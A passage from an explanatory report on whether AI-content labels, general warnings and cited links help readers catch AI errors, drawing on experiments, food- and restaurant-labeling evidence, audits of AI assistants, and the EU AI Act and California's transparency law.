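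Labels on AI-made images have a similar side effect, in that people believe unlabeled images slightly more. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI-made images, and asked whether the events had really happened. Some people saw an "AI-generated" or "Misleading" label on three of the six AI-made images. Each label lowered belief in the images that carried it by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in images without a label rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

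Belief in real photographs rose by 0.024, and belief in AI-made images without a label rose by 0.011, which could be chance. If that difference is real, most of the extra belief went to real photographs, but the study was too small to be sure. Even if belief rose by 0.019 for every unlabelled image, the labels would reduce belief in AI-made images overall as long as they covered more than about 17% of them. Platforms had labelled about a third of the deepfakes in the sample that experts examined this year, so these labels probably help on balance.

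*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same effect on unlabelled content in two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels on AI-made pictures also lowered belief in the accompanying claims, even when the claims were true.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, people who saw labels on AI-made images more often believed misleading claims with human-made pictures. The labels describe how a picture was made, but some readers seem to take them as evidence about whether the claim is true.

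### Whether a general warning lowers reliance

A notice that AI can make mistakes usually appears under every answer, so it can't help a reader tell a right answer from a wrong one. It could make people more careful in general, but the evidence suggests this effect is close to zero.

In one group of Li and Aral's experiment, people first read Google's account of the strengths and weaknesses of its AI search. Trust changed by −0.01 on the seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about ±0.04, and willingness to share changed by +0.01. The warning was mild, because the text mentioned bias and misread sources but also explained how Google reduces such errors. People who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it, so the reassurance may have influenced them more than the caution.

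Telling people that AI wrote the text also had little effect on trust. Li and Aral presented the same answers to another group as ordinary search results and said that AI had not created them. That group's trust was 0.04 points higher, which may be chance, and its willingness to share was 0.14 points higher. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports that result from an experiment with 1,601 Americans. The experiment is closer to a test of reliance because it measured persuasion, whereas a trust rating doesn't show what people would do with an answer.

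General warnings about false news have had mixed results. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes one experiment in which they did not change how true people thought false stories were. In another, a general warning made people rate true headlines as less accurate, but corrections of specific false headlines did not.

Specific warnings have larger effects. When Li and Aral highlighted only the sentences in an answer that conflicted with evidence they had found online, trust was 0.34 points lower than when they also highlighted well-supported sentences in another colour. But a specific warning is useful only if it appears on the answers that need it. In the screenshot experiment, a notice of low confidence lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.15 points on the five-point scale, about equally for right and wrong answers.

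## What readers learn when they do open the source

A cited source can show readers that a particular answer is wrong, which a general warning cannot do. Researchers can measure how often this happens by showing readers a mix of right and wrong answers.

### Links beside right and wrong AI answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight questions each, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had got it right, so participants could rarely rely on what they knew. An invented chatbot called Theta answered every question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

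The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave an answer without an explanation, links raised agreement by 6 points if the answer was right and lowered it by 10 if it was wrong, though 68% of participants still accepted the wrong answer. Real chatbots usually explain their answers, so the bottom two rows are a better guide to ordinary use. In those rows, links lowered agreement with wrong answers by only 6 points, and 77% of participants still accepted them. Links also made participants more confident in their own final answers, even when Theta was wrong, which is consistent with the reassuring effect of unopened links.

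Participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for people who had no links. Opening a source therefore seems to have corrected between 17% (12.8 ÷ 75.8) and 22% (17.5 ÷ 80.5) of the people who would otherwise have been wrong. The real effect may be smaller, because careful people are probably more likely both to open a source and to get the answer right.

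Even 37% is a poor result, since random guessing would have given 50%. Many readers probably didn't find the fact that mattered, because the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate, and so can't have misled many people. Readers who opened a source spent about a minute longer on each question than those who opened nothing, which isn't much time to search one web page, let alone three.

Readers can also catch some mistakes without clicking. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and participants accepted 69.7% of those, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones. That gap is about as large as the one between people who opened a source and those who ignored the links. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such contradictions, which would also help the majority who never open a source.

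How much links help overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the experiment, adding links to explained answers raised participants' accuracy from 47.7% to 51.5%. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have risen from 72.1% to 74.2%.

### Looking beyond the cited page

People outside a laboratory can check an answer anywhere, and many would start with a new search. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let participants do the same. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right half of the time, and used a browser extension to record every page participants visited. For all six questions, 82 participants visited ordinary web pages, while 63 did so for none. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary pages visited.

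The number of ordinary pages people visited made no detectable difference to their accuracy. People who consulted other AI tools did better overall, but this gain was clear only when the chatbot was right. So consulting a second AI tool probably reassured people about right answers more than it corrected wrong ones.

The answers were unusually hard to check because Yazan and colleagues wrote most of the questions about topics on which web pages conflict. When asked which country has the most forest per person, for example, the chatbot wrongly answered French Guiana, which is part of France. A ranking that includes territories could easily seem to confirm that answer. Checking would probably have helped more with a simple date or price.

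### When searching strengthens a false belief

Searching online can also make people more likely to believe misinformation. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, some of which professional fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. The researchers encouraged or required people to search online before deciding. Some experiments compared searchers with a separate group, and others compared the same people's ratings before and after searching.

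| Experiment | Comparison | Rise in false articles rated true | Rise in true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Articles under 48 hours old | Separate groups | 5.7 points | 7.2 points |
| 2. Articles under 48 hours old | Before and after | 7.1 points | 2.1 points (may be chance) |
| 3. The same articles, 3 to 6 months later | Before and after | 6.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 4. Articles about COVID-19 | Before and after | 6.7 points | 3.0 points (may be chance) |
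| 5. Searches recorded | Separate groups | 10.7 points | 15.0 points |

In the first experiment, the share of people who rated a false article true rose from roughly 30% to 36% with searching. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rejected a false article rated it true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their rating to false. Being asked twice may have influenced people's second ratings in the before-and-after experiments, but the experiments with separate groups don't have this problem and found an effect in the same direction.

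Aslett and colleagues think the main reason is that searches about false stories often return other unreliable pages. Publishers of such stories copy one another and use phrases that reliable outlets don't. One article in the fifth experiment warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site. None of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered" did. Searches that used a false article's headline or address returned an unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches.

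Belief rose mainly among people whose results included unreliable sites. Searching made no detectable difference for people who saw only very reliable sites, so good results seem to have prevented harm without correcting anyone. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because people's search terms influenced which results they saw.

Searching also raised belief in true articles, so its overall effect depends on how many of the articles people look up are true. Based on the second experiment's figures, searching would do more good than harm only if more than about 77% of them were true (7.1 ÷ 9.2). Based on the fifth experiment's figures, the threshold would be about 42%. Most news that people read is true, but people presumably search more often for stories they doubt.

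### Responses to the finding

*Query Smarter, Trust Better* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025), a reanalysis of the fifth experiment, comes closest to a reply. It covers 765 searches about false articles, 46.3% of them by people who ended up believing the article. People who rejected the article ran more searches on average than people who believed it (1.82 against 1.53), saw results from more reliable sites and copied fewer words from the headline into their searches. Elsweiler and colleagues conclude that how people search matters more than whether they search.

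Their data support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The reanalysis looks only at people who searched, so it can't show that good searchers did better than people who didn't search. People who already doubted the article may also have chosen more neutral words. The team then tried to teach better searching through the design of the search page. This had limited success, although people who read the full list of results seemed to write better searches afterwards.

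One smaller study found that searching helped. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, and their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The participants were already sceptical before searching, and reliable information about COVID-19 was easy to find by then. Aslett and colleagues ran their COVID-19 experiment in June 2020 with articles less than 72 hours old, and there was probably much less information available to contradict them.

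### Teaching people to check

Professional fact-checkers use a method called *lateral reading*, in which they quickly leave an unfamiliar page and look up what other sites say about its publisher.

Training moderately improves people's ability to judge sources. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of such training, with 17,120 participants. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, so the typical trained person did better than about 66% of untrained people. Training in lateral reading had the largest effect, at 0.55 standard deviations (better than about 71%), though its lead over the other methods could be chance.

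Training changed how people searched (an effect of 0.51) more than it improved their judgments of a source's credibility (0.29). Results varied so much between studies that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anything from a slight harm to a very large benefit. Of the 64 studies, 59 took place in schools or universities, where a teacher can make people practise, and the median course lasted 90 minutes.

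Short lessons for the general public achieve less. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,666 adults in Germany. One group learned lateral reading and another learned to search for evidence about specific claims. Both became slightly better at telling reliable from unreliable information, but some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, the trained groups were no longer detectably better than the control group, partly because all groups had improved.

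The German trial did not find that teaching people to search made them worse at judging news, which is somewhat reassuring after the results of Aslett and colleagues. Lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, and the search lesson raised trust in trustworthy ones.

The effect of a media literacy lesson also depends on what it teaches. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions*, an experiment with 1,336 people, compared lessons on clues within an article, such as odd formatting, with lessons on consulting outside sources. People who learned to look for clues became more sceptical of both true and false news, while those who learned to consult outside sources believed true news more and false news less.

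Lateral reading helps a reader decide whether to trust a website that an AI answer cites, but it doesn't show whether the cited page contains the claim. To find that out, the reader has to open and read the page.

### What is behind the links

Links help only if they lead to pages that are relevant and correct. The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were mostly relevant and correct, but the sources cited in real AI answers are less dependable. About one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews isn't supported by the cited page, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier research showing that statements from other popular AI search engines often weren't supported by their sources.

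Some cited pages are written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 2,848 responses cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could retrieve the text of 19,154. An AI-text detector classified about 16% of these as AI-generated.

| Service | Share of cited pages classified as AI-generated |
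|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share of AI-written pages among the cited sources may be higher. When the researchers tested the detector on 105 articles from websites known for publishing AI-written text, it classified 31% of them as human. If it also missed 31% of the AI-written cited pages, the true share would be about 23%. False alarms would mean the true share is lower, but the detector made none on 200 texts people wrote before 2022. It may do worse on recent pages that a person wrote and then polished with AI.

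An AI-written page isn't necessarily wrong, and Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check the pages for accuracy. The main problem for a reader who checks is that the page's agreement with the answer may mean very little. If the page's author asked a chatbot the same question, both could repeat the same mistake. Readers also have little chance of spotting such pages. The researchers looked for a statement about AI use on 200 of the pages the detector had flagged and found none.

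Lateral reading would often not help either, because a search for what others say about a small site may well find nothing. About 97% of the AI-generated pages came from outside the 25 most cited websites, and many came from small sites that the four services cited only once or twice.

About 9% of the responses had no citations for the reader to open. The share was highest for health questions, at about 12%.

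### Mistakes that the original can and can't reveal

Opening the source helps most when the AI answer has misreported it. If a minister says, "We will not raise fuel duty this year," and an AI answer quotes this as "We will not raise fuel duty," a reader who finds the sentence in the speech will see that the answer left out "this year."

A wrong number can be almost as easy to catch. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Population tables give about 213 million people for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so the share is about 50%. However, the reader has to find both figures and divide them, which may be more work than someone who opens a page for a few seconds will do.

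An omitted fact is harder to catch because the cited page may not contain it either. Suppose a parent asks an AI whether a car seat is safe, and it answers that the seat passed its crash tests, with a link to the 2019 test report. The report supports this, but the manufacturer recalled the seat in 2024 because of a faulty buckle. A parent who opens the report will probably feel more confident. If the warning had been further down the same report, a patient reader could have found it, but one who checked only the crash-test claim would have missed it.

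An answer can also mislead through its choice of sources. Suppose researchers have run 20 trials of a cold remedy that does nothing, each with the usual 5% risk of showing a benefit by chance. On average, one trial will seem to show that the remedy works. An answer that cites only that trial can describe it accurately, and a reader who opens it will find a real journal, a real experiment and the right numbers, but no mention of the other 19 trials.

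The same problem arises when every page a reader finds repeats the same false story, as with the "engineered famine". A system that picks links because they match its answer may put the reader in a similar position, since it is least likely to cite pages that contradict that answer.

A claim can therefore be wrong even when the cited page supports it, and checking the page will usually make readers believe it more. To find the error, the parent would have to search for recalls of the car seat, and the person with a cold would need a review of all the trials. Both have to think of a question that the answer didn't raise, and searching for the answer's own words is unlikely to suggest it.

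## Whether a few people who check can keep producers honest

A parent who reads only the crash-test report won't learn that the manufacturer recalled the car seat. But if one better-informed reader noticed the omission and complained, the AI company could correct the answer for everyone who asked later. Economists have long made a similar argument about shops and contracts, that a minority of careful buyers protects the rest.

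### How many careful buyers a market needs

In *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, Schwartz and Wilde (1979) argue that a shop serving thousands of strangers can't easily tell who has compared prices, so it offers everyone the same deal. If enough customers compare, the shop has to keep the deal good to hold on to them, and customers who don't compare benefit too. The argument assumes that careful buyers want roughly the same things as careless ones and leave when they find a better offer.

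Their example is a market for electric clothes dryers. Each dryer costs the shop $200, and the competitive price is $400. The $200 margin covers fixed costs such as rent. Buyers would pay up to $500 if they knew of nothing cheaper. A shop that raises its price to $500 earns $300 per dryer but loses everyone who has compared prices, so it gains only if it keeps more than two-thirds of its customers (300 × 2/3 = 200). The price therefore stays at $400 if at least a third of buyers visit two or more shops. In general:

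share of careful buyers needed = 1 − (normal margin ÷ margin at the highest price buyers would accept)

The one-third figure depends on the prices in the example. If buyers would pay up to $700 for the same dryer, the higher margin would be $500 and the share needed would be 60%. Schwartz and Wilde thought a third was realistic for household appliances because, in surveys from the time, at least 35% of buyers had visited two or more shops. Others had guessed at the share needed. In the American debate over consumer credit law, one senator argued that 10% of borrowers could "police" the market, while a national commission put the figure between a third and a half.

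Schwartz and Wilde were more cautious about contract terms. Reading a clause takes more effort than reading a price tag, so people who compare prices may still ignore the terms. They proposed that courts and regulators should suspect a fine-print clause if more than a third of the people who compare prices ignore it. They also left out sales in which the seller gets to know the buyer, as with new cars, because a seller who can spot an uninformed buyer can offer that person a worse deal.

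### Software licences and the people who read for others

Only one or two in 1,000 software shoppers open the licence, far below any of these thresholds. Bakos and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on the argument in a market where both theorists and courts had relied on it.

The dryer example shows how little protection such a small group gives. Suppose that 2 buyers in 1,000 would refuse a dryer sold with a harsh clause. A shop that earns $200 per dryer would lose an average of 40 cents per sale by adding the clause, so any clause worth more than that to the shop is profitable. Even this small loss assumes that everyone who opens the contract finds the clause and leaves, but in Marotta-Wurgler's data, people who opened a licence were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided.

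Defenders of the argument can reply that buyers don't need to read the terms if reviewers, journalists and regulators read them for them. Schwartz and Wilde themselves pointed to magazines that rate cars and stereos. In 2009, a single consumer blog set off the protest over Facebook's terms.

This reply is right about famous companies but weaker for the rest of the market. A blogger has good reason to read Facebook's terms but little reason to read a small software firm's. Shoppers also rarely look for reviews of terms, so the reviewer has to reach them some other way or worry the company directly.

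### Food companies that changed their recipes

The best evidence that labels change what producers do comes from food labeling. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies from 11 countries. The table shows its main results, with the range in which the true average probably lies.

| What labels changed | Average change | Probable range | Number of estimates |
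|---|---|---|---|
| Calories people consumed | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Total fat people consumed | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Vegetables people consumed | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

The fall in trans fat, an additive linked to heart disease, is by far the largest effect, although it comes from only three estimates. In the United States, the Nutrition Facts table has had to list trans fat since January 2006, and manufacturers then changed many recipes to reduce or remove it, according to *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children*. They did so even though few shoppers read that line regularly. In Graham and Jeffery's eye-tracking study, about 1% of participants looked at it on almost all products. News about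 the health risks probably also put pressure on companies, so the label may not explain the whole change.

Shangguan and colleagues found no significant change in the calories, saturated fat, sugar or fibre in products, but few studies measured these, so smaller effects may exist. In Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018), the senior researcher, Dariush Mozaffarian, suggests that companies can change additives such as salt and trans fat more easily than natural ingredients. Many of the 60 studies also had no randomly chosen comparison group, and the restaurant studies often covered a single meal.

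Labels that judge a product seem to influence manufacturers more than labels that only give numbers. In *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a review that includes 26 articles on recipe changes, two studies of number-only labels showed no effect, while all but one of the articles on labels that interpret the numbers, such as traffic lights, showed an effect. Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between label types, but they had few estimates for producers and could easily have missed one. Trans fat seems to contradict the review because the American table gives it only as a number, but shoppers need little help interpreting a number that should be zero.

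### Chile's warning labels

Since June 2016, Chile has required a black octagon on the front of packaged foods that exceed limits for sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories. The government tightened the limits in 2018 and 2019, lowering the one for sugar in solid foods from 22.5 grams per 100 grams to 10.

Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, used photographs of packages in Santiago supermarkets from 2015 to 2020 to judge each year's best-selling products by the law's final limits. The share that exceeded at least one limit fell from 70.8% before the law to 52.5% in early 2020, and among liquids from 51.9% to 26.1%. The study had no comparison country. The list of best-sellers also changed from year to year, so part of the fall may come from shoppers switching to products that were already healthier.

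The nutrient levels that companies chose are stronger evidence that the law caused recipe changes. In *Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025) report that many products sat just below the limits after the law, which would be unlikely if companies had changed their recipes for other reasons. Using Walmart's Chilean sales records, they also found that shoppers bought 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories per dollar, partly because they chose differently and partly because the products had changed.

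Whether manufacturers reformulated a product depended heavily on cost. They reformulated nearly all the yogurts that had been above the limits, since a cheap sweetener can replace the sugar. They changed only 5% of the cookies that would otherwise have carried a label, because sugar gives a cookie its bulk and the cookie may crumble without it.

*Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023), an earlier paper on breakfast cereals, shows why companies cared about the labels. Demand for labeled cereals that shoppers had wrongly believed healthy fell 40% relative to cereals without a label, and the fall lasted. Cereals that people already knew were sugary lost few sales, and only for a while. Manufacturers cut the sugar content of cereal by 11.5%, which helps even people who never look at the label. In the paper's economic model, shoppers gain 70% more from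 the labels when manufacturers can change their recipes than when they can't.

Chile doesn't show that a tiny minority can discipline producers, however, because many shoppers responded to the octagon on the front of the package. Labelled products also faced restrictions on advertising to children and a ban on sale in schools. The second phase added a ban on daytime television advertising, according to *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*. Studies of the whole law can't show how much companies would have changed in response to the label alone.

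New York City tried something closer to a label alone when it required chain restaurants to put a warning icon beside menu items very high in sodium. *Changes in consumer purchasing patterns at New York City chain restaurants* found no reduction in the number of such items about a year later. Restaurants may need more than a year to change their menus, but they also lose little business from an icon if diners don't react to it.

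### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display a card in the window with a grade based on county health inspections. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital records before and after the change.

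They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

The fall in illness was the most important evidence. Inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business, but generous marking wouldn't reduce illness as better hygiene should. The finding became famous, and Loewenstein and colleagues called the case "a paradigm for successful disclosure". Nearly 30 places around the world then adopted restaurant grades.

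But the illness finding has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records from five years to 26. The longer series shows a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California that peaked around 1994, so admissions in Los Angeles were already falling before the cards appeared. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that hadn't changed their grading rules, they found nearly the same "effect".

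In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their finding of a fall relative to the rest of California but report that it is not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, since restaurant chains operate across county lines, but it can't explain a decline that began years before the rule, so the outbreak is the better explanation.

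Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the scores or the revenue. The revenue result still suggests that customers rewarded an A, but without the illness data it is harder to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. There is another reason for doubt. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the city's grades to be reliable.

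A better-placed notice can still have an effect. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp began to show San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to the others. An alert on the pages of the worst restaurants lowered purchase intentions by another 9%, and a restaurant that had received an alert was less likely to get a second one. Yelp was an intermediary reading for others, because it put the inspector's result where people were already choosing a restaurant.

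### What producers responded to

In the cases where producers changed, many customers got the same product, somebody could measure what the label stated, and a bad result cost money. The table compares these cases with two that lack some of those conditions.

| Case | Same for all customers? | Measured by | Cost of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans fat on food labels | Yes | Grams per serving | Bad publicity and probably lost sales |
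| Chile's octagons | Yes | Nutrients against a legal limit | Lost sales, advertising limits and no sales in schools |
| Los Angeles grade cards | Yes | Inspectors, imperfectly | About 5% of revenue between an A and a B |
| Software licences | Yes | No agreed score | Very little, since readers buy anyway |
| Answers in a private chat | No | Usually nobody | Very little |

Software licences show that selling everyone the same thing isn't enough. An AI answer in a private chat usually meets none of the conditions. The system writes it for one person, nobody scores it, and the company loses at most one customer if the answer is wrong.

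Millions of people, however, use the same AI model behind the answers. Outsiders can measure its error rate, and the company can lose customers to a rival with a better model. Careful users could therefore protect careless ones if their complaints led the company to improve the model. This is the strongest case for applying Schwartz and Wilde's argument to AI, but it requires somebody to combine the separate errors into a measure that customers or regulators can act on.

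### One reader or ten thousand

The number of people who read the same text makes a large difference to whether anyone reports a mistake in it. Let *c* be the opening rate per reader, *r* the share of openers who find the error and report it, and *n* the number of readers. Each reader reports the error with probability *cr* and fails to with probability 1 − *cr*. If readers act independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *cr*)ⁿ, so:

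chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *cr*)ⁿ

If *c* is 2%, which is in the middle of the range for Google's AI Overviews, and *r* is 5%, a figure invented for illustration, then *cr* is 0.001. An *r* of 5% may be too high. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, opening a source seems to have corrected about a fifth of the people who would otherwise have been wrong, so *r* would reach 5% only if a quarter of those corrected reported the error.

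The independence assumption also makes the result too optimistic, because some errors are almost impossible to find through the link, such as a recall that the cited report doesn't mention. The last column assumes that half of all errors are impossible to find and the other half are twice as easy to find, which keeps the average at 0.001.

| Readers of the same text | All errors equally easy to find | Half of errors impossible to find |
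|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

If the audience is large, someone will almost certainly report an ordinary mistake, but a large audience doesn't help when no reader can see the mistake. Readers may also be less likely to report an error if they assume somebody else already has.

A private answer is in the top row, where the chance of a report is one in 1,000. AI Overviews on common searches are further down, although their text can vary with the wording of the question. A widely shared AI-made image can have far more viewers than the bottom row. The median deepfake in the sample by Rijsbosch and colleagues had 160,000 views. If each view came from a different person and only one viewer in 100,000 recognised and reported the fake, the chance of at least one report would be about 80%.

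The first report usually comes late. At a reporting rate of 0.001 per reader, an average of about 1,000 people read an error before anyone reports it, and the company still has to correct it. Community Notes also come late, typically after about three-quarters of a misleading post's reposts have happened.

One motivated checker can be as effective as many ordinary readers. Suppose an opposing lawyer looks up every decision cited in a brief and catches nine out of ten invented ones. At the rate in the table, it would take about 2,300 ordinary readers to give the same 90% chance that someone reports an invented decision. This is probably why so many of the known cases of AI-invented material come from courts, where the other side wants to find mistakes.

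### Gathering errors from private answers

If a million people each receive a different wrong answer, the same reporting rate of 0.001 produces about 1,000 reports. Nearly all the errors go unreported, but 1,000 reports are plenty to show a company what its system gets wrong.

Outside auditors don't have to wait for complaints. If a system is wrong 10% of the time, an auditor who checks 100 randomly chosen answers will usually estimate its error rate at between 4% and 16%. A larger sample narrows the range, and repeating the audit shows whether the system has improved.

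The BBC and the EBU have audited AI assistants' answers about news. They report that in the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between its first study in early 2025 and a repeat later that year. That is consistent with the first audit having embarrassed the companies into improving. But the companies were also improving their models for other reasons, and the studies had no comparison group of unaudited assistants or subjects.

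The second study, which covered many publishers, found significant problems in 45% of answers. Google's Gemini did worst, with problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of the other assistants, mostly because of poor sourcing (EBU, 2025). A ranking like this gives users a reason to switch, as a B grade in a restaurant window does. It is unknown whether they did, and there is no figure yet for AI comparable to the 5% difference in restaurant revenue.

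Journalists have produced the clearest correction. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews gave misleading answers about liver tests. The overviews listed normal ranges without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so people with abnormal results might have thought they were healthy (Storyboard18). Google then removed the overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for a similar search about liver function tests. Gizmodo (2026) repeated the searches and confirmed that the overviews were gone.

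Google removed the summaries only for specific phrases, not for health searches as a whole, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Google declined to comment on individual removals but told the Guardian that it works on "broad improvements" when overviews miss context, Thurrott reports. Outsiders would need another audit to see any such improvements.

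In the same case, the Guardian could help other readers because it had the time to investigate and an audience too large for Google to ignore. But newspapers choose subjects that are important and easy to explain, as liver tests are, so a wrong answer about one local council's fees will probably never make the news.

**Complaint buttons** under an answer take users almost no effort and could cover every subject. But people can report only the errors they notice. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 77% of participants accepted a wrong answer that came with an explanation and links. A company that relied on complaints would therefore hear more about obviously wrong or annoying answers than about convincing mistakes. The reports also usually go only to the company, so they create no public pressure unless the company publishes them.

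Public databases of incidents make the errors that a few people catch widely known. Damien Charlotin's list of court decisions about AI-fabricated material lets judges, lawyers and journalists see a problem that was scattered across many cases. The problem hasn't stopped, since the list keeps growing. The penalties in these cases fall on the people who filed the material, which gives lawyers a strong reason to check but puts much less pressure on the companies whose systems made it up.

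**Automated citation checks** don't depend on readers, because software can open every cited page and compare it with the claim, even when only one person will see the answer. X's program for writing Community Notes already screens its drafts this way. If a similar check removed 60% of the unsupported claims in AI Overviews and no supported ones, the share of unsupported claims would fall from about one in nine to one in 21.

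The 60% figure is invented, and a real check would also reject some correct claims. It would miss the errors that a reader who opens only the cited page would miss. A checking model similar to the one that wrote the answer may misread a page in the same way. Companies could reduce these risks by letting outsiders test a sample of the answers that passed the check.

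## What laws and courts expect a label and a link to do

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how carefully to check what their systems cite. Lawmakers in Europe, California and China have made rules about marking content as AI-made, which is easier to verify. False content mostly falls under older laws on defamation, advertising and negligence. Courts are now working out how those laws apply when a false statement came with a warning or links, and their answers depend a good deal on what they assume readers do with the warning or links.

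### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, have applied since 2 August 2026. They separate *providers*, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, from *deployers*, who use one professionally. Luxembourg's industry federation summarises the duties in FEDIL's *AI Act update*, and three of them concern misleading content:

- Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, such as a customer-service chatbot, unless this is obvious.
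- Providers must mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a form that software can detect.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The duty for text falls away if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the law gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the hidden marks, a grace period that has now ended. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, FEDIL notes that companies don't have to label content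 they published before the rules applied.

A viewer in the EU should see a notice on a deepfake, but Article 50 doesn't require a way to reach the original or a record of how the file was made. Software must be able to detect the hidden mark, but the article doesn't require anyone to give the public a detector. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes private, non-professional use, so a person who posts a fake flood video for fun has no duty under it to label the video.

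Article 50 does not require the content to be accurate. The AI Act does set accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk, and the Omnibus has postponed the high-risk rules.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced on 10 June the final version of a code that sets out practical steps for meeting these duties. Independent experts drew it up, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), and companies can choose whether to follow it. The law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). The code deals with marking and labelling, so a company could follow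 it closely and still produce false answers.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The state then rewrote it through SB 1000, which became law and took effect on 30 September. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the rewrite extended the act from AI systems with more than a million monthly users to almost any generative AI system that the public can use in California.

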